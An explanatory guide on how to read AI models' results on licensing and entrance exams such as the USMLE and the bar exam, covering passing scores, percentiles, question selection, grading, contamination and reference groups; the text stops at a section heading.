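# How to interpret AI results on human licensing and entrance exams

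## What a score, a percentile and a pass each tell you

States use standardized licensing exams to check whether a person knows enough to practise law, medicine or another regulated profession. Schools and universities use entrance exams, which are also standardized, to choose among applicants when they have too few places for all of them. Since 2023, AI developers and researchers have given both kinds of exam to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have described the results in the terms people use for human candidates, saying that a model "passed" or scored "in the 90th percentile".

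A pass means that a score reached a fixed mark, while a percentile is the share of a particular group of people that the score beat. Neither result implies the other. A reader who wonders whether a model could do a lawyer's work, or whether its knowledge of biology makes it dangerous, first needs to know whether a claim compares the score with a fixed mark or with other people's scores, and what information about the result the claim leaves out.

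### From the answer sheet to the verdict

Doctors in the United States must pass the three exams of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to get a full licence. The second is Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK). USMLE's sample *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026) shows a test date of February 27, 2026, a score of 219, a minimum passing score of 218 and the word PASS.

That result would have begun as a raw score, the number of items (single questions) that the examinee answered correctly. The report omits this number, but it is easy to estimate. Step 2 CK has 316 multiple-choice items, according to USMLE's *Test Delivery Software Updates for Step 2 CK and Step 1* (2026), and USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting* puts the usual passing requirement at approximately 60 percent correct. Someone who barely passes has therefore answered roughly 190 items correctly, if all of them count. The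 total doesn't show which items those were. It also depends on which version of the exam the examinee happened to get, since answering 190 items correctly takes more knowledge on a hard version than on an easy one.

Examiners correct for that luck by converting the raw score to a scaled score, which puts different versions of the exam on a common scale. The USMLE's scale runs from 1 to 300, and a 219 is meant to represent the same level of performance on every version. But a scaled score doesn't directly show how many questions the examinee answered correctly. 219 out of 300 looks like 73 percent, while the examinee probably got closer to 60. Schwartz (2026), who runs psychometrics at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes most US bar exam material, likewise warns that bar scores are neither a percentage correct nor a count of points.

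A percentile is the share of a stated group of people, called the reference group, who scored below a given score. For Step 2 CK, the table in USMLE (2024) uses 69,661 first-time examinees from accredited medical schools in the United States and Canada, who tested between July 2021 and June 2024. In that group, 2 percent scored below 215 and 4 percent below 220, so an examinee with 219 outscored very few of them. The scaled score alone does not contain this information. But percentiles don't show how far apart scores are. A 10-point gain from 245 to 255 moves an examinee from the 37th percentile to the 63rd, while the same gain from 210 to 220 moves an examinee only from the 1st to the 4th, because more examinees score near the middle.

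A percentile also changes when the group of test-takers does, even if the ability behind a given score stays the same. A score of 250 was at the 50th percentile in that table and at the 47th in the next one, which covers 2022 to 2025 and is reproduced in *Passing the USMLE*, a guide from the test-preparation company Kaplan. A score's percentile on one exam also doesn't apply to another, even within the same series. A 220 is at the 4th percentile on Step 2 CK and the 30th on Step 3.

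A pass means that the examinee reached the passing score (also called the cut score), the fixed score required to pass. The examinee's 219 met the passing score of 218, and a 280 would also have been reported as a pass. The result therefore doesn't show how far above the passing score the examinee was, or how uncertain the score is. The sample report estimates that on a fresh set of questions, with no learning or forgetting in between, the examinee's score would fall between 211 and 227 about two-thirds of the time. Much of that range is below 218. A pass also doesn't show which passing score was in force. The programme raised it from 214 to 218 on July 1, 2025, so a 216 was a pass in June of that year and a fail in July.

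### Two ways to read one score

The low percentile and the pass both come from the same score of 219. The percentile is a norm-referenced reading, which compares the score with those of other examinees, while the pass is a criterion-referenced reading, which compares it with a fixed standard. The American Board of Radiology (ABR), which certifies radiologists, uses the driver's licence test as an example of criterion-referenced scoring in *Criterion-Referenced Scoring Compares Performance to a Standard*. Applicants pass if they know enough to drive safely, regardless of how well other people drive.

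The distinction goes back to a short 1963 article in *American Psychologist*, "Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes", by Robert Glaser, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, published by the educators' association ASCD, traces the idea to the Second World War, when Glaser tested trainee bomber crews with the methods of the day, which were mainly meant to compare trainees with one another. He later questioned whether those methods suited situations in which the teaching had worked. A ranking has a first and a last place whether every trainee has learned the job or none has.

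According to *Setting Standards*, a paper on school testing, Glaser's term referred to a description of what students know or have accomplished. Frederiksen and White, in a chapter on computer tutors, likewise connect it with direct information about the particular knowledge and skills a student has attained. A bare pass on a licensing exam gives little of this information. Whether the examinee is a person or an AI model, a pass shows that the total score reached the standard, but not what the examinee knows or where the gaps are.

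Licensing bodies usually report pass or fail because their decision has two outcomes and no quota. The USMLE programme, for example, doesn't fix the percentage of examinees who will pass. A doctor's rank in their year doesn't matter to patients, because it depends on how strong the other examinees were. An admissions office, by contrast, may have 50 places and a thousand competent applicants, so it needs to rank them. Frederiksen and White note that selecting students was one of the main uses of norm-referenced tests from the start.

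Two invented exams with 1,000 candidates each, and no tied scores, show how far apart the readings can lie.

- On the licensing exam, 94 percent pass, so 940 candidates get a licence and 60 do not. The candidate at the 7th percentile has 70 people below. All 60 who failed are among them, and the candidate gets a licence.
- The entrance exam admits the top 5 percent, which is 50 people. The candidate at the 94th percentile has 940 people below and 59 above. Those 59 include all 50 whom the university admits, and the candidate goes home.

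Most people would guess the outcomes the wrong way round if they were told only the percentiles. The first exam is also realistic. In the year to June 2025, 98 percent of first-time examinees from US MD-granting schools passed Step 2 CK, according to USMLE's *Performance Data*.

Institutions do use licensing exams to rank people. Residency programmes, which give new doctors their specialist training, long screened applicants by their scores on Step 1, the first of the three medical exams. Kaplan gives the pressure this created as the main reason Step 1 is now reported only as pass or fail. The competition then moved to Step 2 CK, which still has a numerical score. USMLE advises against selecting people on small differences in that score. It treats two examinees as likely to differ in proficiency only when their scores are at least two "standard errors of difference" apart, or about 16 points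 on Step 2 CK.

### The bar exam, old and new

American lawyers need a licence from the state or territory where they practise, and many of these jurisdictions share the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE). Half of the UBE total comes from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions and lasts six hours (NCBE, 2026). The other half comes from two written parts. The Multistate Essay Examination counts for 30 percent of the total, and the Multistate Performance Test, in which candidates complete short legal tasks, counts for 20 percent. NCBE converts the written scores to the MBE scale and reports the total on a 400-point scale.

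Each jurisdiction then sets its own passing score. The most common is 270, according to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, a paper on the best-known AI exam result. Passing scores can also change. FindLaw, a legal information site, reports that Washington's supreme court lowered the state's passing score by six points and made the change retroactive. People who had fallen just short since 2020 could then reapply with the score they already had, though neither their answers nor their rank had changed.

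The NextGen UBE is replacing the current Uniform Bar Examination (UBE). Until the old exam runs for the last time in February 2028, "passed the bar exam" can refer to either of two tests with different content and scales. Ten jurisdictions gave the new exam for the first time in July 2026, and fifty plan to adopt it by July 2028, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). It covers eight areas of legal doctrine and seven skills, including legal research, client counselling and negotiation.

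Scores on the NextGen UBE run from 500 to 750, and NCBE (2025) recommends a passing score between 610 and 620. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists passing scores from 610 to 616 for the ten jurisdictions in the first sitting. A score of 615 was therefore enough to pass in six of them, including Missouri and Oregon, but not in the other four, which include Maryland and Connecticut.

The new score reports also include "Percent Below", the percentage of examinees at the same sitting who scored lower. Schwartz cautions against reading it as a sign of how close a candidate came to passing. In July, for example, a candidate with 615 in Maryland ranked above one with 611 in Missouri, but only the Missouri candidate passed. Percent Below can also change between February and July for a candidate whose scaled score stays about the same, because different people take the exam.

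NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability* states that the written-answer questions from July 2026 will stay unpublished. Unless NCBE supplies them, a developer who reports a model's NextGen result must have used other material for the written-answer part.

### The three medical exams

Doctors take the USMLE in steps over several years of training. Most take Step 1 after the second year of medical school and Step 3 near the end of the first year of residency. The passing scores below come from USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*. The pass rates are for first-time examinees and cover 2025, except the Step 2 CK rate, which covers the year to June 2025, when the passing score was still 214.

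| Exam | What the examinee must apply | Form | Passing score | Passed, US schools granting the MD | Passed, non-US schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The sciences underlying medicine | 280 multiple-choice items, one day | Pass or fail only, since January 2022 | 93% | 75% |
| Step 2 CK | Clinical knowledge, for care under supervision | 316 multiple-choice items, one day | 218 | 98% | 90% |
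| Step 3 | Clinical knowledge, for unsupervised practice | Multiple-choice items and computer-based case simulations, two days | 200 | 96% | 88% |

A claim that a model "passed the USMLE" should mean that it passed all three Steps, one of which requires managing simulated patients. A high score on a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of Step 2 CK is a much smaller achievement, and it doesn't give an official scaled score unless somebody can convert the raw score.

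### The claims since 2023

The modern run of headlines began on March 14, 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. The announcement combined a criterion-referenced result, the pass, with a norm-referenced one, the percentile. The reported score was 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. If that score is right, it clears the most common passing mark by 28 points. The percentile was less reliable from the start. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* points out that NCBE publishes no official percentiles for the UBE and that states almost always release only pass rates. The "top 10 percent" therefore had to come from an unofficial source. Against other groups of people, the same 298 ranks a good deal lower.

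Licensing bodies were unconvinced for a different reason. In *AI, ChatGPT, and Licensing Exams*, Mueller replied for the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy that the models had answered publicly available practice questions, without the time limits and supervision of a real exam. He added that the exam is only one requirement for entering a profession. Candidates normally also have to complete a degree and a period of supervised practice, and show good character. Some of Mueller's doubts were about how well the systems of 2023 could reason, and those doubts apply only to systems of that time. His point about the other requirements applies to any model, however capable, because the exam's designers relied on those requirements to cover what the exam leaves out.

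By 2026, claims about AI exam results had moved from passing to scoring close to the maximum, including on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. Near the top of a scale, neither a percentile nor a pass distinguishes between candidates. In the USMLE's table for Step 2 CK, every listed score from 280 to 300 has a percentile of 100 and is more than 60 points above the passing score. Two models scoring 282 and 298 would both pass with the same percentile, although the lower-scoring one gets more questions wrong. Whether those extra mistakes would matter to a patient depends on which questions they were, which the reported score doesn't show.

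## Checking which questions the model answered and how they were scored

The body that runs a human licensing exam writes the questions, keeps them secret and decides how to mark the answers, but a company or research team testing an AI model makes most of those choices itself. One such choice can turn a fail into a pass. The things to check, in order, are where the questions came from, which ones the testers left out, how they counted unclear answers, who marked the written work, whether the model's training data included the questions, and how the testers asked them and how many times.

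The USMLE is the best-documented case. In January 2023, medical news sites reported that ChatGPT had passed it. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence and ran the test again, giving ChatGPT 3.5 all 377 sample questions then on the USMLE website, three times each. They worked at the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which co-sponsors the exam, so they could look up how real examinees had done on each question.

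### Where the questions came from

Yaneva and colleagues looked at four papers behind the claims that AI systems had passed the USMLE. No system in those papers had answered a real USMLE form, because the programme doesn't release its forms to outside researchers.

Two of the papers used MedQA, a collection of medical questions. One of them describes MedQA as made up of USMLE questions, but most of its questions come from test-preparation websites. MedQA scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show whether a model would pass the USMLE, since the questions may be easier or harder than those on the real exam.

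The other two papers used official sample questions, which had once appeared on real exams. The choice of questions can greatly affect the score. In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT both official samples and questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students. ChatGPT answered 64.4 percent of the official Step 1 samples correctly, but only 44 percent of the AMBOSS questions for Step 1. For Step 2 CK, the figures were 57.8 and 42 percent. The passing requirement is roughly 60 percent, so a tester could have reported that the same version of ChatGPT passed Step 1 or clearly failed it, depending on which set of questions they used.

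Even the official samples are shorter than a real exam. The Step 1 set has 120 questions, against about 280 on a real form, and the Step 3 set has 137, against about 500. The programme also applies stricter rules on content and difficulty to real forms than to the samples. Yaneva and colleagues judged the Step 1 and Step 2 CK samples about as hard as real forms, but the Step 3 samples notably easier. A model that scores 60 percent on the Step 3 samples would probably score lower on the real exam.

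The methods section usually shows whether the model was tested on the actual exam. "Sample", "practice", "USMLE-style" or the name of a dataset all mean that it wasn't. The questions may also cover only part of the exam. For instance, *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2026) compares five models on Step 1 questions, so its results don't show how well they would do on the other two Steps.

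### Which questions the testers left out

ChatGPT 3.5 could read only text, so most testers removed questions with pictures or graphs. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, started with 376 official sample questions and kept 305. Gilson and colleagues also dropped questions whose answer options came as a table. USMLE (2023) objected that such tests left out pictures, heart sounds and the computer-based case simulations, and concluded that there was too little evidence that AI could pass.

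Yaneva and colleagues kept all the questions, including those with pictures or similar elements, and sent ChatGPT only the text, so we can see how leaving those questions out changes a score. On Step 1, ChatGPT averaged 63 percent over the three runs on all 120 questions and 68 percent on the 93 that were purely text, so leaving out the other 27 would have raised its score by five percentage points. On Step 2 CK, where only 12 of the 120 questions had a picture or similar element, the average was 70 percent either way.

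ChatGPT did better than chance on picture questions even though it couldn't see the pictures. It answered between 41 and 52 percent of them correctly on Step 1, and sometimes described in detail a graph it hadn't been given. The picture may not have been needed to reach the answer, or the model may have learned from similar descriptions in its training data. Yaneva and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. Either way, a correct answer to a picture question is weak evidence that a model can interpret the picture.

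Human scores on the remaining questions show whether leaving out questions with images makes an exam easier. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* checked this for three sittings of the German medical licensing exam and found that students' scores stayed about the same. But leaving out these questions can still change how much each subject counts. Radiology, dermatology and cardiology rely heavily on images, and biostatistics questions often include graphs, so a text-only test gives these subjects less weight. A model that is weak in them loses fewer marks than an equally weak human would on the full exam. ChatGPT, for example, got about a third of the questions on biostatistics, research ethics and related topics right, compared with about two-thirds of the rest.

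The quickest check is to compare the number of questions scored with the number in the full set. Kung and colleagues scored 305 of 376 questions, or 81 percent of the set. If a report gives only the percentage correct, the reader can't tell how much of the exam is missing.

### How unclear answers counted

A human candidate marks one option or none, but a language model may name two, choose one that isn't on the list, or write a paragraph without settling on an answer. The tester has to decide how to handle such responses, and that decision can change the model's score by nearly twenty points.

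Kung and colleagues called such responses indeterminate and reported their results with and without them. On Step 1, ChatGPT scored 55.1 percent with indeterminate responses dropped and 36.1 percent with them counted as incorrect. In round numbers, out of every 100 questions it got 36 right and 29 wrong, and gave no clear answer to 35. Dropping those 35 leaves 36 right out of 65, or 55 percent. The USMLE scores out of all the questions, because an examinee gets no credit for a question left blank.

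The paper's conclusion also depends on how indeterminate responses are counted. Kung and colleagues gave ChatGPT the questions in three formats for each of the three Steps, producing nine results. With indeterminate responses dropped, five of the nine results are above 60 percent, and Kung and colleagues describe ChatGPT as "comfortably within the passing range". With those responses counted as wrong, none reaches 60 percent.

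Yaneva and colleagues gave credit only when ChatGPT named the official answer as the single correct one. Two raters scored each response separately, and the lead author settled disagreements. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the three studies that used the official samples. Where three figures appear, each is from a different run.

| Study and scoring | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
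|---|---|---|---|
| Kung and colleagues, unclear answers dropped | 55.1 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Kung and colleagues, unclear answers counted as wrong | 36.1 | 56.9 | 54.9 |
| Gilson and colleagues | 64.4 | 57.8 | Not tested |
| Yaneva and colleagues, text-only questions | 66.7, 69.9, 67.7 | 70.4, 67.6, 72.2 | 60.5, 59.7, 65.3 |
| Yaneva and colleagues, all questions | 60.8, 64.2, 64.2 | 70.8, 67.5, 71.7 | 59.1, 58.4, 63.5 |

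All three teams tested ChatGPT on what appear to be the same public questions within a few months of each other, yet their Step 1 results ranged from 36 to 70 percent. Yaneva and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's performance was consistent with a pass on Step 1 and Step 2 CK. They did not conclude the same for Step 3, because the samples were easier than the exam and left out the simulations. On a real Step 3 form, they expected at least two of the three runs to fall below 60 percent.

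These results date from 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed the one tested. In the German study, GPT-3.5 answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 85 percent, well above the 60 percent passing mark. By 2025 a company was claiming 100 percent on the USMLE. How unclear answers are scored may matter less for strong models, which give fewer of them, but unfinished tests raise the same issue.

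A model's score can depend on whether unanswered questions are counted. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which settles disputes over public contracts. The exam begins with a 50-question knowledge test. Claude 4 Sonnet answered only 30 questions in the hour allowed because it reached its provider's limit on the number of requests. It got 20 right, which is two-thirds of the questions it answered but only 40 percent of the test. The paper reports both figures, and the 40 percent is the one comparable to a human result.

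### Who marked the written answers

Anyone with the official key can mark multiple-choice answers, but marking essays takes judgement, and half of the Uniform Bar Examination is written. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on the six essay questions and two practical tasks from July 2022. Two of these researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the answers together. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts, and most jurisdictions treat a 4 as a passing answer.

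Martínez's re-evaluation of the result criticizes this marking as well as the "top 10 percent" claim. NCBE gives its graders guidelines and a sheet of expected points for each question, but the GPT-4 team didn't report using such a rubric. The team compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good" answers published by the state of Maryland. Maryland doesn't say what scores those answers received, so a grader who finds GPT-4's answer about as good still doesn't know whether it deserves a 4 or a 5.

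Martínez also points out that the two markers had no reported training in bar grading. Official graders learn a common procedure, then independently mark a set of 30 essays until they agree on what each score means. The two markers also knew at first that they were marking GPT-4's work, so their expectations of the model may have affected their scores. The team later gave blinded samples to other lawyers, but Martínez doubts that this fixes the problem, since those lawyers seem to have had no rubric or bar-grading training either.

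Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce NCBE's process. They say that they debated each score and tried to err on the low side, and that the outside reviewers' assessments were at least as high as their own. Any error was therefore unlikely to be big enough to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. They also published GPT-4's answers and the scores they gave them, so that readers could check the grading.

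"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" reports 157 points for GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. The total of 297 is 27 above the most common passing score of 270. Each mark on the six-point scale is worth about 33 points across the written half, so GPT-4 would fail only if its written answers deserved an average below about 3.4, instead of the 4.2 they received. Martínez accepts that the marking would have to be wildly inaccurate for that to happen. The percentile is much more sensitive to marking errors, because a few points on the essays move GPT-4 past a large number of people.

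Converting the marks to points adds more uncertainty. The 140 points match a straight proportion of the marks, since 4.2 is 70 percent of 6 and 140 is 70 percent of 200, but NCBE's conversion to the MBE scale can give a different number even when every mark is right. The pass looks fairly safe, but 297 is an estimate of what official graders would have awarded.

Many testers now use a second model to mark answers, which saves the cost of human markers. This method is often called "LLM-as-a-judge". Karp and colleagues compared it with official marking on the second part of the Polish exam, which asks candidates to write a judgment in a fictional dispute. This part is worth 100 points, and candidates need 50 to pass. The exam committee marked the three models' judgments by its usual standards. The researchers then gave the same judgments to another model, GPT-4o, together with the official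 marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Total from the committee | Total from GPT-4o | Committee's mark for legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three models, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. They disagreed mostly about substance. On language and style, worth 10 points, the committee and GPT-4o gave GPT-4.1 and Claude nearly the same marks. But the committee found that the judgments cited wrong provisions and some that don't exist, and it considered these errors serious enough to disqualify every judgment regardless of its total. GPT-4o missed most of these errors. It also barely distinguished between the judgments: its highest and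 lowest totals were 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee.

The committee at first found some of the judgments convincing because they read like professional documents, but changed its mind on closer reading. This suggests that the automated marking went wrong by responding mainly to form. A grader that does this will reward language models for writing fluently, which is what they do best.

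Three judgments in one case, all marked by GPT-4o, which is now an old model, can't show that every AI grader inflates scores. A newer one might do much better. But only the comparison with the committee's marks revealed that GPT-4o's were unreliable. When a report uses a model as grader, the reader should check whether qualified people also marked at least some of the same answers. If they didn't, there is little evidence that the written part deserved a pass.

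### Whether the model had seen the questions

Contamination is the presence of exam questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may repeat an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, so any question that has been online for a while may be in the training data.

The most direct way to check whether a model saw the questions in training is to search its training data for them. Katz and colleagues had OpenAI do this for the bar exam questions, and OpenAI reported that the questions were not in GPT-4's training data. Outsiders can't repeat such a search, because developers rarely release the data. A search for matching text can also miss reworded questions.

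Outsiders can check whether a model could have seen exam questions in training by comparing the questions' release date with the end of the model's training data. Kung and colleagues used sample questions released in June 2022, and ChatGPT's training data ended before that year. They also spot-checked that Google had not indexed the answers or explanations any earlier. This is good evidence that ChatGPT had not seen the questions, but a model whose training data runs into 2023 or later may have seen them.

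A third approach is to compare a model's score on old, public questions with its score on newly written ones. The Polish exam allows this comparison because Karp and colleagues tested the models on 249 public knowledge questions from earlier years and on the 50 questions of the 2025 exam, which the researchers hadn't seen in advance. Without access to any documents, all three models did worse on the new questions. GPT-4.1 fell from 77.9 to 72 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet from 69.5 to 64 percent, and Bielik from 65.9 to 64 percent.

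Contamination would produce a drop like that, but this drop is weak evidence of it. GPT-4.1's six-point fall is only three questions on a 50-question test, and the examining committee told the researchers that the two sets differed in difficulty. Human scores on both sets would make the comparison stronger. If people also do worse on the new questions, those questions are probably harder, but if only the model does worse, contamination becomes the more likely explanation.

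The Polish results also show a kind of prior exposure that no search of the training data would detect. The researchers had built a system that looked up statutes and past rulings before the model answered, and they had refined it on the old questions. With that system, GPT-4.1 scored 88.4 percent on the old questions and 74 percent on the new ones, a much bigger fall than when it answered from memory alone. A simpler search system, which had done worse on the old questions, reached 84 percent on the new ones. When testers choose the set-up that works best on a particular set of questions, the score on that set is likely to be too high, even if the model has never seen any of them. Readers should therefore check whether the testers refined their set-up on the same questions they used for the reported score.

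### How the testers asked, and how often

A model can answer the same question differently when the wording around it changes. Kung and colleagues tested ChatGPT on Step 1 questions in three formats. Excluding unclear answers, it scored 55.1 percent when given the questions exactly as examinees see them, 62.3 percent when it also had to justify its choice, and 68 percent when the testers removed the answer options and asked an open question.

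The model may also get more obvious help. AMBOSS offers users a tip when they are stuck on a question. When Gilson and colleagues included the tips, ChatGPT's score on the Step 1 questions rose from 44 to 56 percent. On the bar exam, Katz and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gave fuller answers when it handled one part of an essay question at a time, so they split the questions up and lightly reworded the parts into full sentences. Human candidates get the whole question at once and have to divide their time among its parts. Even on multiple-choice questions, where there is less to rearrange, Martínez found that a carefully prepared prompt raised GPT-4's bar accuracy from 70.9 to 79.5 percent.

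Trying several prompts is a legitimate way to find out the most a model can do, and a lawyer or doctor who uses the model at work will also write prompts with some care. But it is unfair to compare the result with that of a human who had no such help. Access to documents creates the same problem. In Poland the models could search the law while human candidates had to rely on memory, and the committee's impression was that a person with the same access would have got everything right.

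A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the number of runs matters. Yaneva and colleagues found that ChatGPT was right in some runs and wrong in others on 76 of the 377 questions, or 20 percent. The total scores don't show this variation. On Step 1, ChatGPT got 73, 77 and 77 of the 120 questions right, but its answers to 26 questions changed between right and wrong, and those changes largely cancelled out.

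Those totals mean that ChatGPT was right all three times on between 59 and 67 of the 120 questions, and right at least once on between 85 and 93. A tester could report the same three runs as 49 to 56 percent (right every time), 63 percent (the average) or 71 to 78 percent (right at least once). The average is most like a human exam result, because a candidate gets one attempt at each question. The share of questions it got right every time may be more informative for someone who would act on a single answer.

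Testers can also run a model under many settings and publish only the best result. Some of the bar exam researchers had earlier reported 50.3 percent for an older OpenAI model on multiple-choice bar questions. Katz and colleagues explain that this score came from the best combination of prompt and settings, and that the averages were between 42 and 46 percent. For GPT-4, they report the average over all their runs, three for each combination of prompt and settings. Karp and colleagues came closer to exam conditions by allowing a single timed attempt and no corrections afterwards. If a claim gives one score and doesn't mention runs, the score could be a best result, an average or a single attempt.

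### Checking a claim of 100 percent

In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for doctors, announced "the first AI in history to score a perfect 100%" on the USMLE. The announcement briefly describes the method, in enough detail to apply most of the checks.

OpenEvidence used questions that Kung and colleagues had compiled from the official USMLE samples of June 2022, rather than a USMLE form, and left out every question with an image. If it kept the same questions as Kung and colleagues, about 305 remained. The Step 3 questions among them are easier than those on the real exam, and the samples contain none of the case simulations that count towards a Step 3 score.

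The company also changed the answer key. It corrected what it describes as a recording error in one Step 3 question, and it rejected the official answer to another, on which its system had disagreed with the key. Seven psychiatrists agreed with the system's answer, and the company says the official US label for the antidepressant in question also supports it. That answer may well be right, but an examinee who gave it would have lost the mark, so under the official key the system's score is at least one question short of perfect. The announcement doesn't mention a similar review of the questions on which the system and the key agreed. If the key has other mistakes, the system may have received credit for giving the same wrong answers.

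The biggest gap is the lack of any described check for contamination. By 2025 the questions had been public for about three years, and Kung and colleagues had also made their inputs and ChatGPT's responses available. OpenEvidence doesn't say whether it checked if its system had encountered any of this material, either in training or through the medical sources it searches. Roger (2023) reported in *OpenEvidence's gen AI bests ChatGPT, Med-PaLM 2 on US medical licensing exam* that the company had already used the official 2022 sample exam for an earlier claim of more than 90 percent.

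Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, has since argued against repeated testing. In July 2026 he disputed a rival's top score on NOHARM, a new benchmark that checks whether AI advice on 1,100 real clinical cases could harm patients. He told Fortune (2026) that a rigorous study doesn't let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. His objection is fair, and it also applies to a second score on the 2022 samples.

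The announcement gives neither the prompt nor the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether the system would get every question right again. It does include an explanation of each answer, so doctors can check the reasoning. The description supports a narrower claim, that the system correctly answered all the text-only questions in a public practice set from 2022, according to an answer key the company had amended. On the same material in 2023, ChatGPT got about two-thirds of the text-only questions right. The announcement gives no way to estimate how much of that improvement would carry over to questions the system had not seen before.

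## Computing a percentile against the right group of people

Even a score that passes all those checks has no single percentile, because the percentile depends on the group the score is compared with. OpenAI placed GPT-4's score of 298 on the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) around the top 10 percent of test takers. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez kept the score and changed only the reference group. The percentile fell from about 90 to 68, then to 62, then to below 50.

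| Reference group | Whole exam (298 points) | Multiple-choice half (158) | Written half (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February examinees, Illinois, 2019 | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July examinees, Illinois, 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time examinees | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last row has two figures for the whole exam because Martínez's results section gives 45 and his abstract gives 48. The percentile for the written half changes most with the comparison group. GPT-4's essays scored higher than those of two-thirds of the February examinees, but higher than those of only about one in seven of the people who passed.

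### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI had no official UBE percentiles to use in 2023, because licensing doesn't depend on a candidate's rank and states reported little more than pass rates. In its technical report, OpenAI explained how it calculated percentiles for many of the other exams GPT-4 took, but gave no method or source for the bar exam. The closest thing to a source is a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentions a percentile chart from a recent sitting.

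That chart came from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own bar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. The two exams were similar enough for candidates elsewhere to use the Illinois charts as a rough guide. According to *How to Interpret Your Bar Exam Score Report*, by the test-preparation company JD Advising, a score of 280 in February 2019 was at about the 72nd percentile and 300 was at about the 90th, which puts 298 at roughly the 88th.

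The July 2018 chart ranks the same scores much lower. On the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, a score of 140 was at the 49th percentile in July 2018 and at the 73rd in February 2019, according to *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), a post on a bar tutor's blog.

Two of the researchers' institutions announced the result without making the reference group clear. Illinois Tech, where Katz teaches, wrote that GPT-4 got 75 percent on the bar exam in the test by Katz and colleagues, enough for the 90th percentile. Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper* gives the same 75 percent but puts GPT-4 in the top 15 percent. The 75 percent is GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice half alone. GPT-4's score on that half is at the 86th percentile among July examinees, which fits "top 15 percent", while the 90th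 percentile fits the whole exam among February examinees. Both announcements may therefore have a basis, but a reader can't tell that they use different parts of the exam and different groups of examinees.

The *2025 Statistics* from NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner, include national score distributions for the UBE. Anyone who claims a UBE percentile for a model can now use these instead of an old chart from one state.

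### Why February examinees score lower

February's lower scores reflect a weaker group of examinees, not harder questions. Reshetar (2022), NCBE's director of assessment and research, explains that NCBE builds the February and July exams to the same specifications and repeats a small set of MBE questions from one sitting to another. A group that does worse on the repeated questions is weaker. NCBE uses this comparison to adjust scaled scores for any difference in difficulty, so a 140 should represent the same performance in either month.

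The difference comes from who takes the exam. In February 2019, about 62 percent of examinees had failed before, and these repeaters averaged 131.2 on the MBE. In July 2019, about 65 percent were taking the exam for the first time, and they averaged 145.1. The overall averages were 134.0 in February and 141.1 in July. In the February chart, the most common UBE passing score, 270, is at the 58th percentile, so someone who barely passed would outrank more than half of the February examinees.

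Leaving out the repeaters wouldn't make the February group equivalent to the July group. February's first-timers averaged 135.6, nearly 10 points below July's. Reshetar suggests that many of February's first-timers had put off the July exam or had graduated earlier or later than their classmates, and so faced different challenges. In 2025, 60 percent of February's first-timers passed, compared with 79 percent of July's, according to The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026).

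The *Snapshot* defines a first-time examinee as someone who has not sat the exam before in the same jurisdiction, so a person who failed in Ohio and then tried in New York counts as a first-timer. By that definition, 61 percent of examinees in February 2025 were repeaters. *National Bar Exam Scores Fall to Historic Low in February 2025* (2025), a trade-press report on NCBE's data for the MBE, gives the share as 71 percent. Different definitions may explain part of the gap.

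The comparison group also changes when states adopt or drop the exam. The MBE average in February 2025 was 130.8, the lowest since the exam began in 1972, and NCBE officials attributed part of the fall to California's switch to its own exam. Ten fewer jurisdictions used the MBE in July 2026, but The Bar Examiner (2026) reports that their absence made no meaningful difference to the average. A percentile should therefore come with the month and year of the exam as well as a description of the test takers.

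### Working out the percentile

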